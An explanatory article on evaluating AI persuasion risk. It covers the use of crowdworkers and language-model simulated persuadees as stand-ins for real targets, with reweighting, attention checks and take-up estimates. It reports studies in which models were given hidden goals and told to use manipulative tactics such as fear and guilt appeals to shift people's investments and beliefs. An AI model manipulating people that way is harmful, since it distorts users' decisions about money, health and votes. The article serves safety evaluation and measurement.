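# Crowdworkers and simulated audiences as stand-ins for the real targets of AI persuasion

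## What a stand-in audience is and why persuasion tests use one

A persuasion test measures how far an AI system can change what people believe or do. The persuader is the party attempting the change, and the persuadee is the party it tries to persuade. AI companies and regulators now use these tests when judging new models, because a system that argues well enough could sell bad investments or swing votes. Researchers rarely test investors deciding about their own savings or voters in the middle of a campaign. They mostly use crowdworkers, who complete online studies for pay through a platform such as Prolific, or simulated persuadees, which are programs (usually prompted language models) that play the person being persuaded.

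A study's target audience is the people its conclusion is about, and its proxy audience is the people or models that researchers test. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to split an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, one steady and one risky, and had some of them discuss the choice with a chatbot. The concern behind a study like this is for someone else, perhaps a 55-year-old saver who asks a chatbot where to put her pension. The participant came for the fee, will never own either fund and has about a dollar of bonus at stake, while the saver has a question of her own, could lose years of income, and can close the window and ask her brother. It isn't obvious which of them is easier to persuade, because the participant has little reason to resist but also little reason to care.

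### The standard session

Tests on people commonly follow a plan like the fund study's. The participant first reads a short description of each fund and rates, on a scale from 0 to 100, what share of the money it should get. This records their view before any attempt to persuade them. The researchers then randomly assign the participant to a condition. In the conversation condition, the participant exchanges at least five turns with a model instructed to favour one of the funds. In the comparison condition, the participant turns over cards that make a one-sided case in fixed text. Everyone then divides the money again and chooses whether to take some small action based on that decision, such as staking the bonus. At the end, the researchers disclose that no investment took place.

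Persuasion tests measure the treatment effect, which is the average difference in outcome between people exposed to the persuader and a randomly assigned comparison group.

treatment effect = average final rating after the conversation − average final rating in the comparison group

Suppose, with invented figures, that both groups start by putting an average of 50% of the money into the risky fund, and that the model and the cards both argue for that fund. The average rises to 62% after the conversation and to 55% after the cards. People who talked to the model moved by 12 points, but the treatment effect is only the 7-point difference between the groups, because the cards also moved people and some of the change may come from answering the same question twice. Since participants were randomly assigned, the groups should have differed only by chance at the start, so a researcher can credit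 the 7 points to the conversation.

The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the comparison condition. If the second group had read about gardening, the same conversation might have scored closer to 12. A comparison with one-sided cards measures what talking to a model adds to reading a slanted leaflet, and the effect will usually look smaller than one measured against nothing.

Papers report differences between percentages in percentage points (pp), and many use the same term for shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. A 7-point rise in an average rating could mean that nearly everyone moved up slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely, and the two would have very different implications for the saver's pension.

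### The session with a language model as persuadee

A persuasion test can replace the crowdworker with a program and keep the same basic session. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the persuader tries to convince a simulated person, played by a model, to eat less meat. The simulated person has one of two personas and one of two settings. Each persuader holds twenty five-round conversations for each combination, or eighty in total. The model playing the person fills in a questionnaire about its intentions after the first round and again after the last. The score is the change between the two, from −6 to +6.

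This differs from the session with people in two ways. A round consists of a message from the persuader and a reply, so the "before" measurement comes after the persuader's opening pitch, and the score excludes whatever that pitch achieved. The score is also a simple before-and-after change, like the 12 points in the fund example, with no comparison group to subtract. That may matter little when comparing two persuaders against the same persuadee, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to read the score as the effect of persuasion.

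Researchers can reset a simulated audience and test every persuader against an identical opponent, which they cannot do with people. But twenty runs with one persona show how much a single model's answers vary from run to run, and provide little evidence of how much meat-eaters differ from one another.

### Why researchers accept the substitution

The most obvious reason to use a stand-in audience is cost. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 participants to study a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, and a study of that size for each of fifteen models would need about 150,000. Dementaviciute and colleagues use automated tests partly because comparing models through human studies is expensive. Using crowdworkers also saves money. Recruiting them through a platform is far easier than assembling savers close to retirement, and a finance minister would probably not take part at all.

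Ethics sets a harder limit than cost, because more funding cannot remove it. An experiment that talked real savers into ruinous pensions would settle the question, but nobody should run it. Akbulut and colleagues regard inducing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, so they use low-level, apparent harm as an indicator of serious harm instead. This is why the funds are invented. Experimenters across the field have to remove the stake that would make the outcome harmful, so a gap between proxy and target remains even in a well-funded study with the right participants.

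Simulated persuadees avoid this restriction because no one is harmed when a language model hands over imaginary savings, so researchers can use them to study fraud and other tactics that would be unethical to try on people. But manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's mind, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests with simulated users are limited by how realistic the simulation is.

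Time is another reason to use stand-ins. A pension choice plays out over decades, but a developer wants an answer before releasing a model. Much of the demand for stand-ins comes from rules that tie testing to the release.

### Who relies on the results

The main such document in the European Union is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Tests on a few thousand crowdworkers may indicate how large populations would respond, but it is much less clear what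 they indicate about decision-makers.

Signatories to the Code must carry out a full assessment before they place a model on the market, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. During development they also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, which need not be as rigorous. The Code lists simulations among the acceptable methods even for the full assessment, but signatories must then ensure external validity, meaning that the results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. They may show this by documenting how the test setting differs from the real one. The Code's wording concerns the model's behaviour, but in a persuasion test at least as much of the difference lies in the audience, so documenting only the prompts and the software would leave out a large part of it.

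Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company introduced in September 2025 and still labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and may use lighter versions of its tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that later versions remain below the threshold. The crowdworker study of invented funds grew out of testing Gemini 3 Pro under this framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities assessed.

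Older documents give a partial picture of persuasion testing at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, both from 2024, use a language model as the target of persuasion, and outside researchers, including Dementaviciute and colleagues, still run them. Akbulut and colleagues also cite two public documents that refer to manipulation or related ideas: Anthropic's 2024 work on measuring persuasiveness and OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which states how the company wants its models to behave. These sources don't establish which persuasion tests either company now runs before a release.

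### Direction, ranking and size

A result transfers if it holds in the target audience as well as the proxy audience. It can transfer in direction, ranking or size, and whether any of these tests is good enough depends on which kind of transfer the user needs. Direction transfers if a persuader that moves crowdworkers towards the risky fund also moves savers towards it. Ranking transfers if the order of persuaders from most to least effective is the same in both audiences. Size transfers if the effect is about as large in both audiences. The figures below are invented treatment effects, in percentage points, for three persuaders.

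| Audience | Persuader A | Persuader B | Persuader C | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy audience | 6 | 4 | 2 | |
| Target audience, case 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Direction and ranking |
| Target audience, case 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Direction |
| Target audience, case 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | Ranking |

If every effect were exactly the same size in the stand-in audience and the real one, the direction of each effect and the ranking of the persuaders would also match. In practice, sizes match only roughly, and a rough match can still reverse the order of two persuaders with similar effects. Case 3 is less intuitive because the ranking stays the same even though, with the real audience, one persuader has no effect and another moves people away from the view it argues for.

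Knowing the direction of an effect is enough to decide what to study next. If conversations with an AI push crowdworkers towards riskier funds, a developer has grounds to study financial advice more closely, whatever the exact effect on savers. A null result deserves more suspicion, because crowdworkers' unchanged choices about an imaginary $1,000 are weak evidence that a worried saver wouldn't be persuaded.

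A developer comparing two models needs a test that ranks them correctly. Under the Code, a new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and so avoid some of the obligations, if among other conditions it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk. A developer relying on this rule doesn't need to know how many savers either model would mislead, because the reference model's own acceptability has to be established separately, normally by a full assessment. But the ranking has to be right, and automated persuasion tests currently disagree about how models rank. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared how nine tests ranked fifteen models, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. After they set aside one unreliable test, the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25.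 Across all nine tests, seven different models came first. Dementaviciute and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to models that refuse some tasks and attempt others. Their study had no human target audience, so it can't show which test is right, but tests that disagree this much can't all match how the models would rank among savers.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires an estimate of its size. Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may use a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on size, since it includes the word "substantially". A crude estimate is enough for a model far below such a threshold, but if a model is close to it, the error in applying a result from crowdworkers to savers could change the decision.

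Size is also the hardest of the three to pin down, partly because it depends on the scale. Akbulut and colleagues report their effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. If an odds ratio of 2 for staking real money carried over perfectly, the persuader would raise the share of people staking it from 10% to about 18% in one audience and from 50% to about 67% in another. That is about 8 more people in every hundred in the first audience and 17 more in the second. Working out the harm therefore requires knowing how many people in the target audience would have staked money without a persuader, and a crowdworker study does not provide that figure.

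Signatories to the Code must leave a safety margin for this uncertainty, and the Code gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to take into account. For a persuasion test, that accuracy depends largely on how often results from paid participants and language models have held up among the real targets.

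## Defining the target audience and comparing it with the paid sample

Researchers have to write down who the real targets are before they can check whether a result from crowdworkers holds among them. "Savers", for example, is too loose because it covers both a 30-year-old with a few hundred dollars in an app and a 55-year-old deciding what to do with her pension, and a chatbot may sway one much more than the other. A usable description includes who the people are, how firm their beliefs already are, what they stand to lose and where they encounter the AI.

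### Describing the audience

For the pension case, the description might begin with people within ten years of retirement who manage their own savings and have asked a chatbot about money at least once. Without the last condition, the audience would include people who never use chatbots, and the researcher would have to work out whether they would talk to one at all. The description also needs numbers, such as the share of these people who have a financial adviser, because any later correction depends on those numbers.

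How firmly people hold a belief is a likely moderator, meaning a characteristic of the audience or setting that changes the size of the treatment effect. It is easy to confuse with the position they hold. In the fund study, a participant who starts at 50 on the 0 to 100 scale may have decided after some thought that an even split is prudent, or may have picked the middle because they have no idea. The participant with no idea is probably easier to move. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask people before the conversation starts how sure they are, or how long they have held the view.

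What is at stake and where someone encounters the AI depend more on the situation than on the person. The same saver, deciding about the same pension, might encounter the AI in her bank's app, in a general assistant she has used for a year, or through a link from a stranger. She may have looked for the advice or received it unprompted.

Statistics can correct for differences between the people in the sample and the target audience, but not for differences in their situations. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) uses a framework that divides the problem of applying a result elsewhere into units (the people), treatments, outcomes and settings. If a sample has too few people with firm views, a researcher can give more weight to the ones it does have. But weighting can't make a choice about an imaginary $1,000 equivalent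 to a choice about a real pension.

### Reweighting the sample to match the target

The correction for people is a weighted average:

effect in the target = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a conversation with a model moves people with weak prior beliefs by 12 percentage points and people with firm prior beliefs by 4. Three quarters of the paid sample have weak prior beliefs, but only a fifth of the target audience do.

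| | Weak priors | Firm priors | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the group | 12 pp | 4 pp | |
| Share of the paid sample | 75% | 25% | 10 pp |
| Share of the target audience | 20% | 80% | 5.6 pp |

The average effect is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10 pp in the sample and 0.20 × 12 + 0.80 × 4 = 5.6 pp in the target. A developer who reported the sample average would therefore overstate the effect on the target by almost 80%, even though the persuader and each group's response are the same in both.

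The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the study had 1,000 participants, the 250 with firm views would supply four fifths of the weight. If answers vary about as much in both groups, the corrected estimate is roughly as precise as an unweighted one from 380 people. A researcher who knows the target in advance can get a more precise estimate by recruiting more people with firm views than by giving extra weight to a few.

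The correction also depends on accurate shares. If 40% of the target audience had weak priors, the corrected estimate would be 7.2 pp instead of 5.6. Survey firms usually weight by age, sex and education because official statistics supply those shares, but this helps only if those characteristics, or something closely tied to them, affect how far people's views move. No census records how firmly people hold their views on investment funds, so the researcher would have to survey the target audience.

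An assumption that is harder to defend is that people in the same group respond alike whether or not they belong to a paid panel. A crowdworker with a firm view of an invented fund formed it two minutes ago, while a saver may have held hers since she lost money in a crash. If savers with firm views would move by 1 pp instead of 4, the effect in the target would be 3.2 pp. The corrected estimate of 5.6 pp would then be too high, though closer than the uncorrected 10. The formula also assumes that the treatment, outcome and setting stay the same.

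Weighting fails altogether when a group is missing from the sample, because there are no participants to weight up. Suppose 30% of the target audience have a financial adviser they would call before acting, 20% have weak priors and no adviser, and 50% have firm priors and no adviser. If nobody in the sample has an adviser, the two groups without one contribute 2.4 and 2.0 pp to the overall effect, and the advised group contributes 0.3 times an unknown effect. Without new data, a researcher can only try plausible values for that unknown. If the advised group moves by between 0 and 12 pp, the effect in the target lies between 4.4 and 8 pp. That range may be narrow enough for some decisions, but when the missing group makes up most of the target, as it would for finance ministers, the sample provides almost no basis for an estimate.

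### Who takes part in paid panels

Most crowdworkers belong to opt-in panels, whose members differ from the public in fairly regular ways. In 2016 the Pew Research Center compared ten online samples in the United States and found that adults with a high school education or less made up 21% of the average sample before weighting, about half their share of the population. The samples also tended to overrepresent non-Hispanic white people and people aged 65 or over, though less consistently.

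Pew found that how closely a sample matched the population on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education was a poor guide to its accuracy. Pew was judging survey estimates, not treatment effects, but the same caution applies to persuasion experiments. A panel that advertises a "representative" sample has usually matched it to the population on a few demographic characteristics, but probably not on how firmly people hold their beliefs about pensions.

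Panels have changed since 2016, and *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* offers a more recent comparison. It covers 13,053 respondents on nine platforms and uses a large American election survey from 2020 as its benchmark. Platforms that fill demographic quotas, admitting a set number of people from each group, came closer to the population, even on attitudes that the quotas did not cover. But their respondents gave poorer-quality answers, largely because more of them were on mobile phones. A researcher testing persuasion may therefore have to choose between a sample that looks more like the public and one that takes in the arguments properly.

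Crowdworkers also differ from the target audience in experience. In the 2010s, social scientists came to rely heavily on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers often completed dozens of academic surveys in a week. Someone with that much practice may recognise that a fund is invented, or may already have argued with several research chatbots. The saver asking about her pension is probably doing so for the first time.

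Paid participants may also know AI better than the target audience does, because they spend so much time working online. It isn't clear how this would affect the result. Experienced users might notice sooner that a chatbot is arguing for one side, but they might also be more used to taking a chatbot's advice. Researchers can measure familiarity with AI. Akbulut and colleagues asked their participants to rate statements about their skill with AI applications and about whether AI would improve their lives, and gave those in the finance studies a short quiz on interest, inflation and spreading risk. But they asked after the conversation, and talking to a persuasive chatbot could itself change how people feel about AI. Researchers who want to use these answers to form groups for reweighting should collect them before the conversation.

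### The case that paid samples are good enough

Despite these differences, results from paid samples mostly haven't been far off in ordinary survey experiments, where researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) compared 20 experiments across MTurk and national samples and found a correlation of 0.75 between the effects in the two. A further 12 experiments, which yielded 40 pairs of effects, gave a correlation of 0.85.

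Correlations this high are good evidence that effects rank similarly in the two groups, but weaker evidence that they are similar in size, because the correlation would still be 1 if every effect were exactly twice as large among crowdworkers.

Coppock and colleagues went back to these two projects to ask why the results agreed. They used 27 pairs of studies with 101,745 survey responses in all. Each pair had an original experiment on a nationally representative American sample and a repeat on MTurk with an identical protocol. Most of the national samples came from a panel that recruits people through randomly chosen telephone numbers and addresses, and gives internet access to anyone who lacks it. The topics included immigration, the death penalty, gun control and free trade.

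They split the participants into 16 overlapping subgroups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, and estimated each treatment's effect in each subgroup. For every subgroup, they fitted a line relating the national effects to the MTurk effects, allowing for sampling error in both. A slope of 1 would mean the effects corresponded in size. With a slope of 0.8, a 10-point gap between two treatments' effects on MTurk would be 8 points in the national sample.

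The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates. Every confidence interval except the one for conservatives included 1, but some were wide, so Coppock and colleagues decline to claim a perfect match. Fifteen of the 16 slopes were below 1, so effects on MTurk may run slightly large, although the subgroups share participants and the slopes are therefore not independent evidence.

The direction of effects was even more consistent across the two samples. A subgroup's effect differed significantly between the national sample and MTurk in 59 of 393 comparisons, but the two effects were never both significant and opposite in sign.

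Such different samples could agree on average for two reasons. People may respond differently, but in ways unrelated to whether they join a panel, or they may respond much alike. To decide between these, Coppock and colleagues checked within each study whether the subgroups that moved most in the national sample also moved most on MTurk. Mostly they didn't. Subgroup effects were close to the study's overall average in both samples, and the differences found in one sample did not consistently reappear in the other. Coppock and colleagues therefore favour the second explanation, that most treatments moved everyone by a similar amount.

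If that is right, an effect measured in the sample transfers easily to the target audience. When every group in the reweighting formula has the same effect, say 7 pp, the result is 7 pp whatever the groups' shares are, because the shares add up to 100%. A sample can then be too young, too educated and too liberal and still give the right effect. Its members may start with different opinions than the public, which would bias an opinion poll, but a treatment effect depends on how far people move, not where they start. Even leaving out a group entirely doesn't change the estimate if its members would have moved as much as everyone else.

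This argument depends on treatments having similar effects across groups, and not all treatments do. Krupnikov and Levine (2014) studied treatments they expected to affect groups differently, and the correlation between their MTurk results and those from a commercial panel was only 0.41. Coppock and colleagues also acknowledge that their subgroups were small and their categories coarse, so they could have missed moderate differences. They reply that differences which take very large samples to detect can't be very big, and they doubt that there is much variation across the characteristics they didn't measure because they found so little across the ones they did.

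That reply is fairly persuasive for the kind of experiment they studied, but less so for the pension case. The subgroups were demographic and political, and none separated people by how firm their views were or how much they had at stake. The national samples also consisted of people who had agreed to join a panel, and participants answered questions after reading short, fixed material. A model that replies to each person's objections could make the effects more even, by finding an argument that suits each person, or less even, by doing well with people who engage and badly with people who don't. Experiments with fixed texts can't show which would happen.

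### The Google DeepMind study across three domains

Akbulut and colleagues are much more cautious about whether results transfer. Their crowdworkers took part in nine studies, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Each study had between 838 and 1,362 participants.

Participants in the finance domain divided money between the two invented funds. Those in public policy rated their support for a proposal from their own country, such as ending federal funding for public broadcasters in the United States or replacing farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment in India. Those in health chose a concern, such as poor sleep, and stated a preference between two invented supplements. One worked fast but left some users groggy the next morning, and the other was slower and gentler.

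About a third of the participants in each domain saw only the one-sided cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The rest talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but its instructions left out those tactics and told it not to deceive or invent facts.

The researchers turned the change in each rating into a yes-or-no outcome. Participants who began neutral, or on the side the model or cards supported, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who began on the opposite side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. A move from 45 to 55 therefore counted as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 did not count. The researchers also recorded whether people would take actions they believed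 to be real, such as signing a petition, seeing an adviser or giving up part of their bonus.

Measured by odds ratios against the cards, the model did best in finance, less well in public policy and worst in health. With manipulative instructions, its odds ratios for strengthened beliefs were 4.76, 1.46 and 1.04 respectively. But an odds ratio also depends on how well the cards did, and the underlying counts are as follows.

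| Share of participants whose view strengthened | After the cards | After the model with a goal only | After the model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Health participants were the most likely to end up with a stronger view after talking to the model told to manipulate, and finance participants were the least likely. The cards varied most between domains. In finance they presented analysts' arguments for and against each fund and strengthened few people's views, while in health they presented reviews from a focus group and worked about as well as the model. Akbulut and colleagues say the cards partly explain the difference between domains, but on this outcome the cards account for nearly all of it.

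The model told to manipulate flipped the beliefs of 65% of its opponents in finance, 55% in health and 49% in public policy, compared with 35%, 46% and 31% for the cards. On this measure, finance has both the highest raw share and the highest odds ratio. Health has a higher raw share than public policy but a lower odds ratio. Starting positions may have differed between the domains, so even the raw shares are only roughly comparable.

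Health participants also found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than other participants did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it duller to talk to. A low score in health may therefore partly reflect a restrained model and strong cards, so it is not good evidence that patients are hard to persuade.

Actions followed the odds ratios more closely. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the model told to manipulate staked bonus money, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In public policy, the model made people significantly more willing to sign a petition but not significantly more willing to donate. In health, it had no detectable effect on either action.

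### The same study across three countries

Outcomes differed between countries in every domain and on every measure. In Akbulut and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 tests. The two exceptions were comparisons with the United Kingdom on flipped beliefs, one in public policy and one in finance. The United Kingdom and the United States were much closer to each other, with no significant difference in seven of the 12 tests in the paper's table (the main text gives nine of 14).

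In health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views but more likely to commit to an action or part with money, so the results do not suggest an audience that is simply easier or harder to persuade. A developer who had tested only Americans, and only on stated beliefs, would have missed this difference.

The 22 country tests and the evidence from Coppock and colleagues measure different things. For the country tests, the researchers pooled everyone in a country, including the third who only read cards. The tests therefore compare how often people in each country strengthened their views, signed or paid, whatever they had been exposed to, rather than how much the AI added. If 50% of people in one country signed a petition after reading cards and 60% after talking to a model, while in another country the figures were 20% and 30%, a large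 enough study would find a highly significant difference between the countries, even though the model added 10 pp in both. The AI's effect could therefore have been the same across the countries behind the 22 results, or very different.

The causes of the differences between countries are also hard to separate. Akbulut and colleagues describe their adaptation of the tasks as minimal, but in the public policy task, participants in each country argued about different proposals, and some proposals are easier to argue for than others. Indian participants in that task could give up a bonus of ₹180, while participants elsewhere could give up $3 or £3. In the investment task, the payout table put the loss at half the stake for everyone, but the instructions warned Indian participants that they could lose "part or all" of it and told British and American participants that they could lose half. This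 difference in wording could change how many people invest, even if culture had no effect.

Recruitment is another possible cause. One team supported data collection in India and another in Britain and America, and paid online workers in India may differ more from their country's general population than American ones do from theirs. Culture may well matter too, but the study can't separate its effect from those of recruitment or the tasks.

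The researchers could easily fix part of this by subtracting the cards' result from the model's within each country and then comparing the differences. The subtraction would give the AI's effect in each country, which the reweighting formula requires. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, which would let others do the same analysis. It would take a further study, with the same proposal, the same instructions and equivalent stakes in all three countries, to find out whether a difference in those effects came from the people or from the task.

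## Checking attention, exposure and whether a person is answering

A sample that matches the target audience can still mislead, because some paid participants click through without reading. A study can also overexpose participants by keeping them in a conversation that most of the target audience would never have started.

Careless participants lower the measured effect. If a conversation moves attentive people by 10 percentage points and does nothing to the 20% who ignore it, the average effect is 0.80 × 10 = 8 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting 8 points as reliably as 10 takes about 56% more participants.

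Forced exposure, a design in which participants must read the message or hold the conversation, overstates the effect a message would have outside the study. The reweighting example put a conversation's effect in the target audience at 5.6 pp, but only people who have the conversation can be moved by it. If 5% of the audience takes it up, and those people respond like the average member, the average shift across the audience is 0.05 × 5.6 = 0.28 pp. Forced exposure therefore overstates the effect by a factor of 20 in this example, while carelessness reduced it by only a fifth, so the two errors don't come close to cancelling.

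How much take-up matters depends on the target audience. A saver who asks a chatbot about her pension has already started the conversation, so the estimated effect doesn't need to be reduced to account for take-up. A fraudster who sends links to strangers has to get them to click first. Even with low take-up, an effect of 0.28 percentage points across an audience of ten million could mean 28,000 changed minds.

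### Attention checks, minimum lengths and time limits

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it should get right. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life* is a psychology study with 509 participants from the panel CloudResearch Connect. The researchers showed participants two short lines of text and asked them to type only the highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capital letters. The researchers removed the 69 people (14%) who typed something else or nothing.

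Researchers can also hide a check among the task's own questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 140 undergraduates 30 hard reasoning questions with three very easy ones mixed in, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The students then discussed five of the hard questions with a chatbot. The researchers removed 14 students who missed an easy question, two who averaged under five seconds per response, and one who admitted to using outside sources.

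Those students answered 96% of the easy questions correctly, yet a tenth of them failed because a single wrong answer was enough to fail. The share of "careless" participants in a study therefore depends partly on how strict the rule is. A participant who passes has read the check, but may still skim the persuader's arguments ten minutes later.

Minimum conversation lengths deal with this more directly. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges in the fund study. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) fixed the length at five turns for 480 Japanese crowdworkers who discussed healthy eating with a chatbot. Before the conversation, participants had to pass a practice test in which they judged whether the listener in each of ten short exchanges had accepted the persuasion. A minimum length gives everyone a similar amount of exposure, but a participant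 can meet it with five one-word replies. It also keeps people in a conversation they might have left after one message outside a study.

Time limits are cruder still. A very short time suggests that someone didn't read, but a long one may mean that they thought carefully or that they took a break.

Every check also changes who remains in the sample. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, warns that difficult screening tasks can filter out less educated people and non-native speakers. If a chatbot persuades those people more than others, the check lowers the measured effect while appearing to improve the data. Researchers who plan to reweight should therefore calculate each group's share of the sample after exclusions.

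### Removing people after the conversation

The timing of a check matters as much as the choice of check, because random assignment makes the groups comparable and removing people afterwards can undo this.

Suppose a conversation has no effect on people's ratings. Half the people in each group are patient and give an average final rating of 60, and the other half are impatient and give an average of 40, so both groups should average 50. The conversation is tedious, and half of its impatient participants leave or are excluded for failing a check at the end. Everyone in the comparison group finishes its short set of cards. For every 100 people who started the conversation, 75 remain, and their average rating is (50 × 60 + 25 × 40) ÷ 75 = 53.3. The study therefore reports an effect of 3.3 points, which comes entirely from the loss of impatient participants.

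Applying the same rule to both groups doesn't solve this, because a long conversation and a set of cards cause different people to fail. Researchers can avoid it by placing checks before random assignment, or at least before the groups' experiences differ, and keeping everyone who passes. Jones and colleagues' easy questions came before the conversations, so the chatbot couldn't affect who failed them. Their rule on outside sources is less safe, since a student whose chatbot keeps giving bad advice has more reason to look things up, but the rule removed only one person, so it can't have mattered much.

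Early checks also separate people who read nothing in any study from people who stopped paying attention because the chatbot became repetitive. The first group is a problem with the sample, but the second is evidence about the chatbot, and excluding it would make a dull chatbot look more persuasive than it is. In the Google DeepMind study, participants in the health domain found the model more repetitive than others did, so excluding those who got bored could have changed how the domains compared.

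When people leave before giving a final rating, researchers can report how many left each group and calculate how much the missing ratings could change the result. Suppose 90% of the conversation group finishes with an average rating of 60, and everyone in the comparison group finishes with an average of 55. The apparent effect is 5 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, including the missing tenth could put the conversation group's average anywhere from 54 to 64, so the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 9. Those limits are extreme, but a modest difference in dropout can leave even the direction of the effect uncertain. Giving the comparison group an equally long chat about something unrelated should make unequal dropout less likely.

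### Letting people decline the conversation

The most direct way to account for take-up is to offer the conversation to a random half of the audience and compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. In the earlier example, the difference would be 0.28 pp. Dividing by the 5% take-up gives an effect of 5.6 pp among the people who talked, provided that the offer itself didn't affect anyone who declined. But detecting an effect one twentieth as large takes about 400 times as many people, which helps explain why most researchers force exposure.

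A cheaper design asks participants what they would choose and then randomly splits them into two groups. The researchers randomly assign each member of the first group to the message or to something else, and let members of the second choose freely. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues (2019) used this design to study partisan media.

For a chatbot, the group with no choice would show whether people who want the conversation respond differently from people who don't. An ordinary forced-exposure study can't show this because it gives only the average effect across both. If 20% of people would accept the conversation and forced exposure has an average effect of 5.6 pp, the willing might move by 8 pp and the unwilling by 5, or the willing by 2 and the unwilling by 6.5. If only the willing talk to the chatbot, the shift across the whole audience is 1.6 pp in the first case and 0.4 pp in the second.

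The group that can freely accept or decline a conversation shows whether people do what they said they would. But participants in a paid survey have already set the time aside, so accepting is easy for them. Someone scrolling past an advertisement has to stop what they are doing, so fewer people probably accept outside a survey panel.

### The cost of getting people to talk

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured some of that difference. They began with two experiments on Prolific. In the first, 5,198 participants watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower state tuition fees, or discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points after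 five weeks. About a third of the participants didn't return for the later survey, and Chen and colleagues tested whether the loss differed between conditions. The second experiment covered three policies and replaced the teacher with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot was again no more persuasive than the advertisements.

They then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one statement. A second advertisement offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 typed at least one statement and 73 (less than 1%) typed at least two. If each of those 73 conversations had the 5 pp lasting effect from the experiment, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 pp.

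To compare a chatbot with ordinary campaigning, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of one exposure by the effect of one exposure.

| Method | Cost per exposure | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta advertisement | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Campaign video on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

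The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the effects in the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, on the grounds that real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts overestimate them. It assumes the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. If both kept 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot between about $340 and $530.

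Chen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They also found from the transcripts that people on Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. The $53 figure includes anyone who typed a single statement, whereas the median participant in the experiments took four turns. Counting only users who typed twice raises the cost to about $73. The ranking of the two methods is therefore very uncertain, but the low take-up was observed directly, and it limited how many people the chatbot could reach at any level of spending.

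*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models on two issues and found that, once people were exposed to them, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. This stronger effect lowers the cost per persuaded voter, but the models still can't persuade people who scroll past the invitation.

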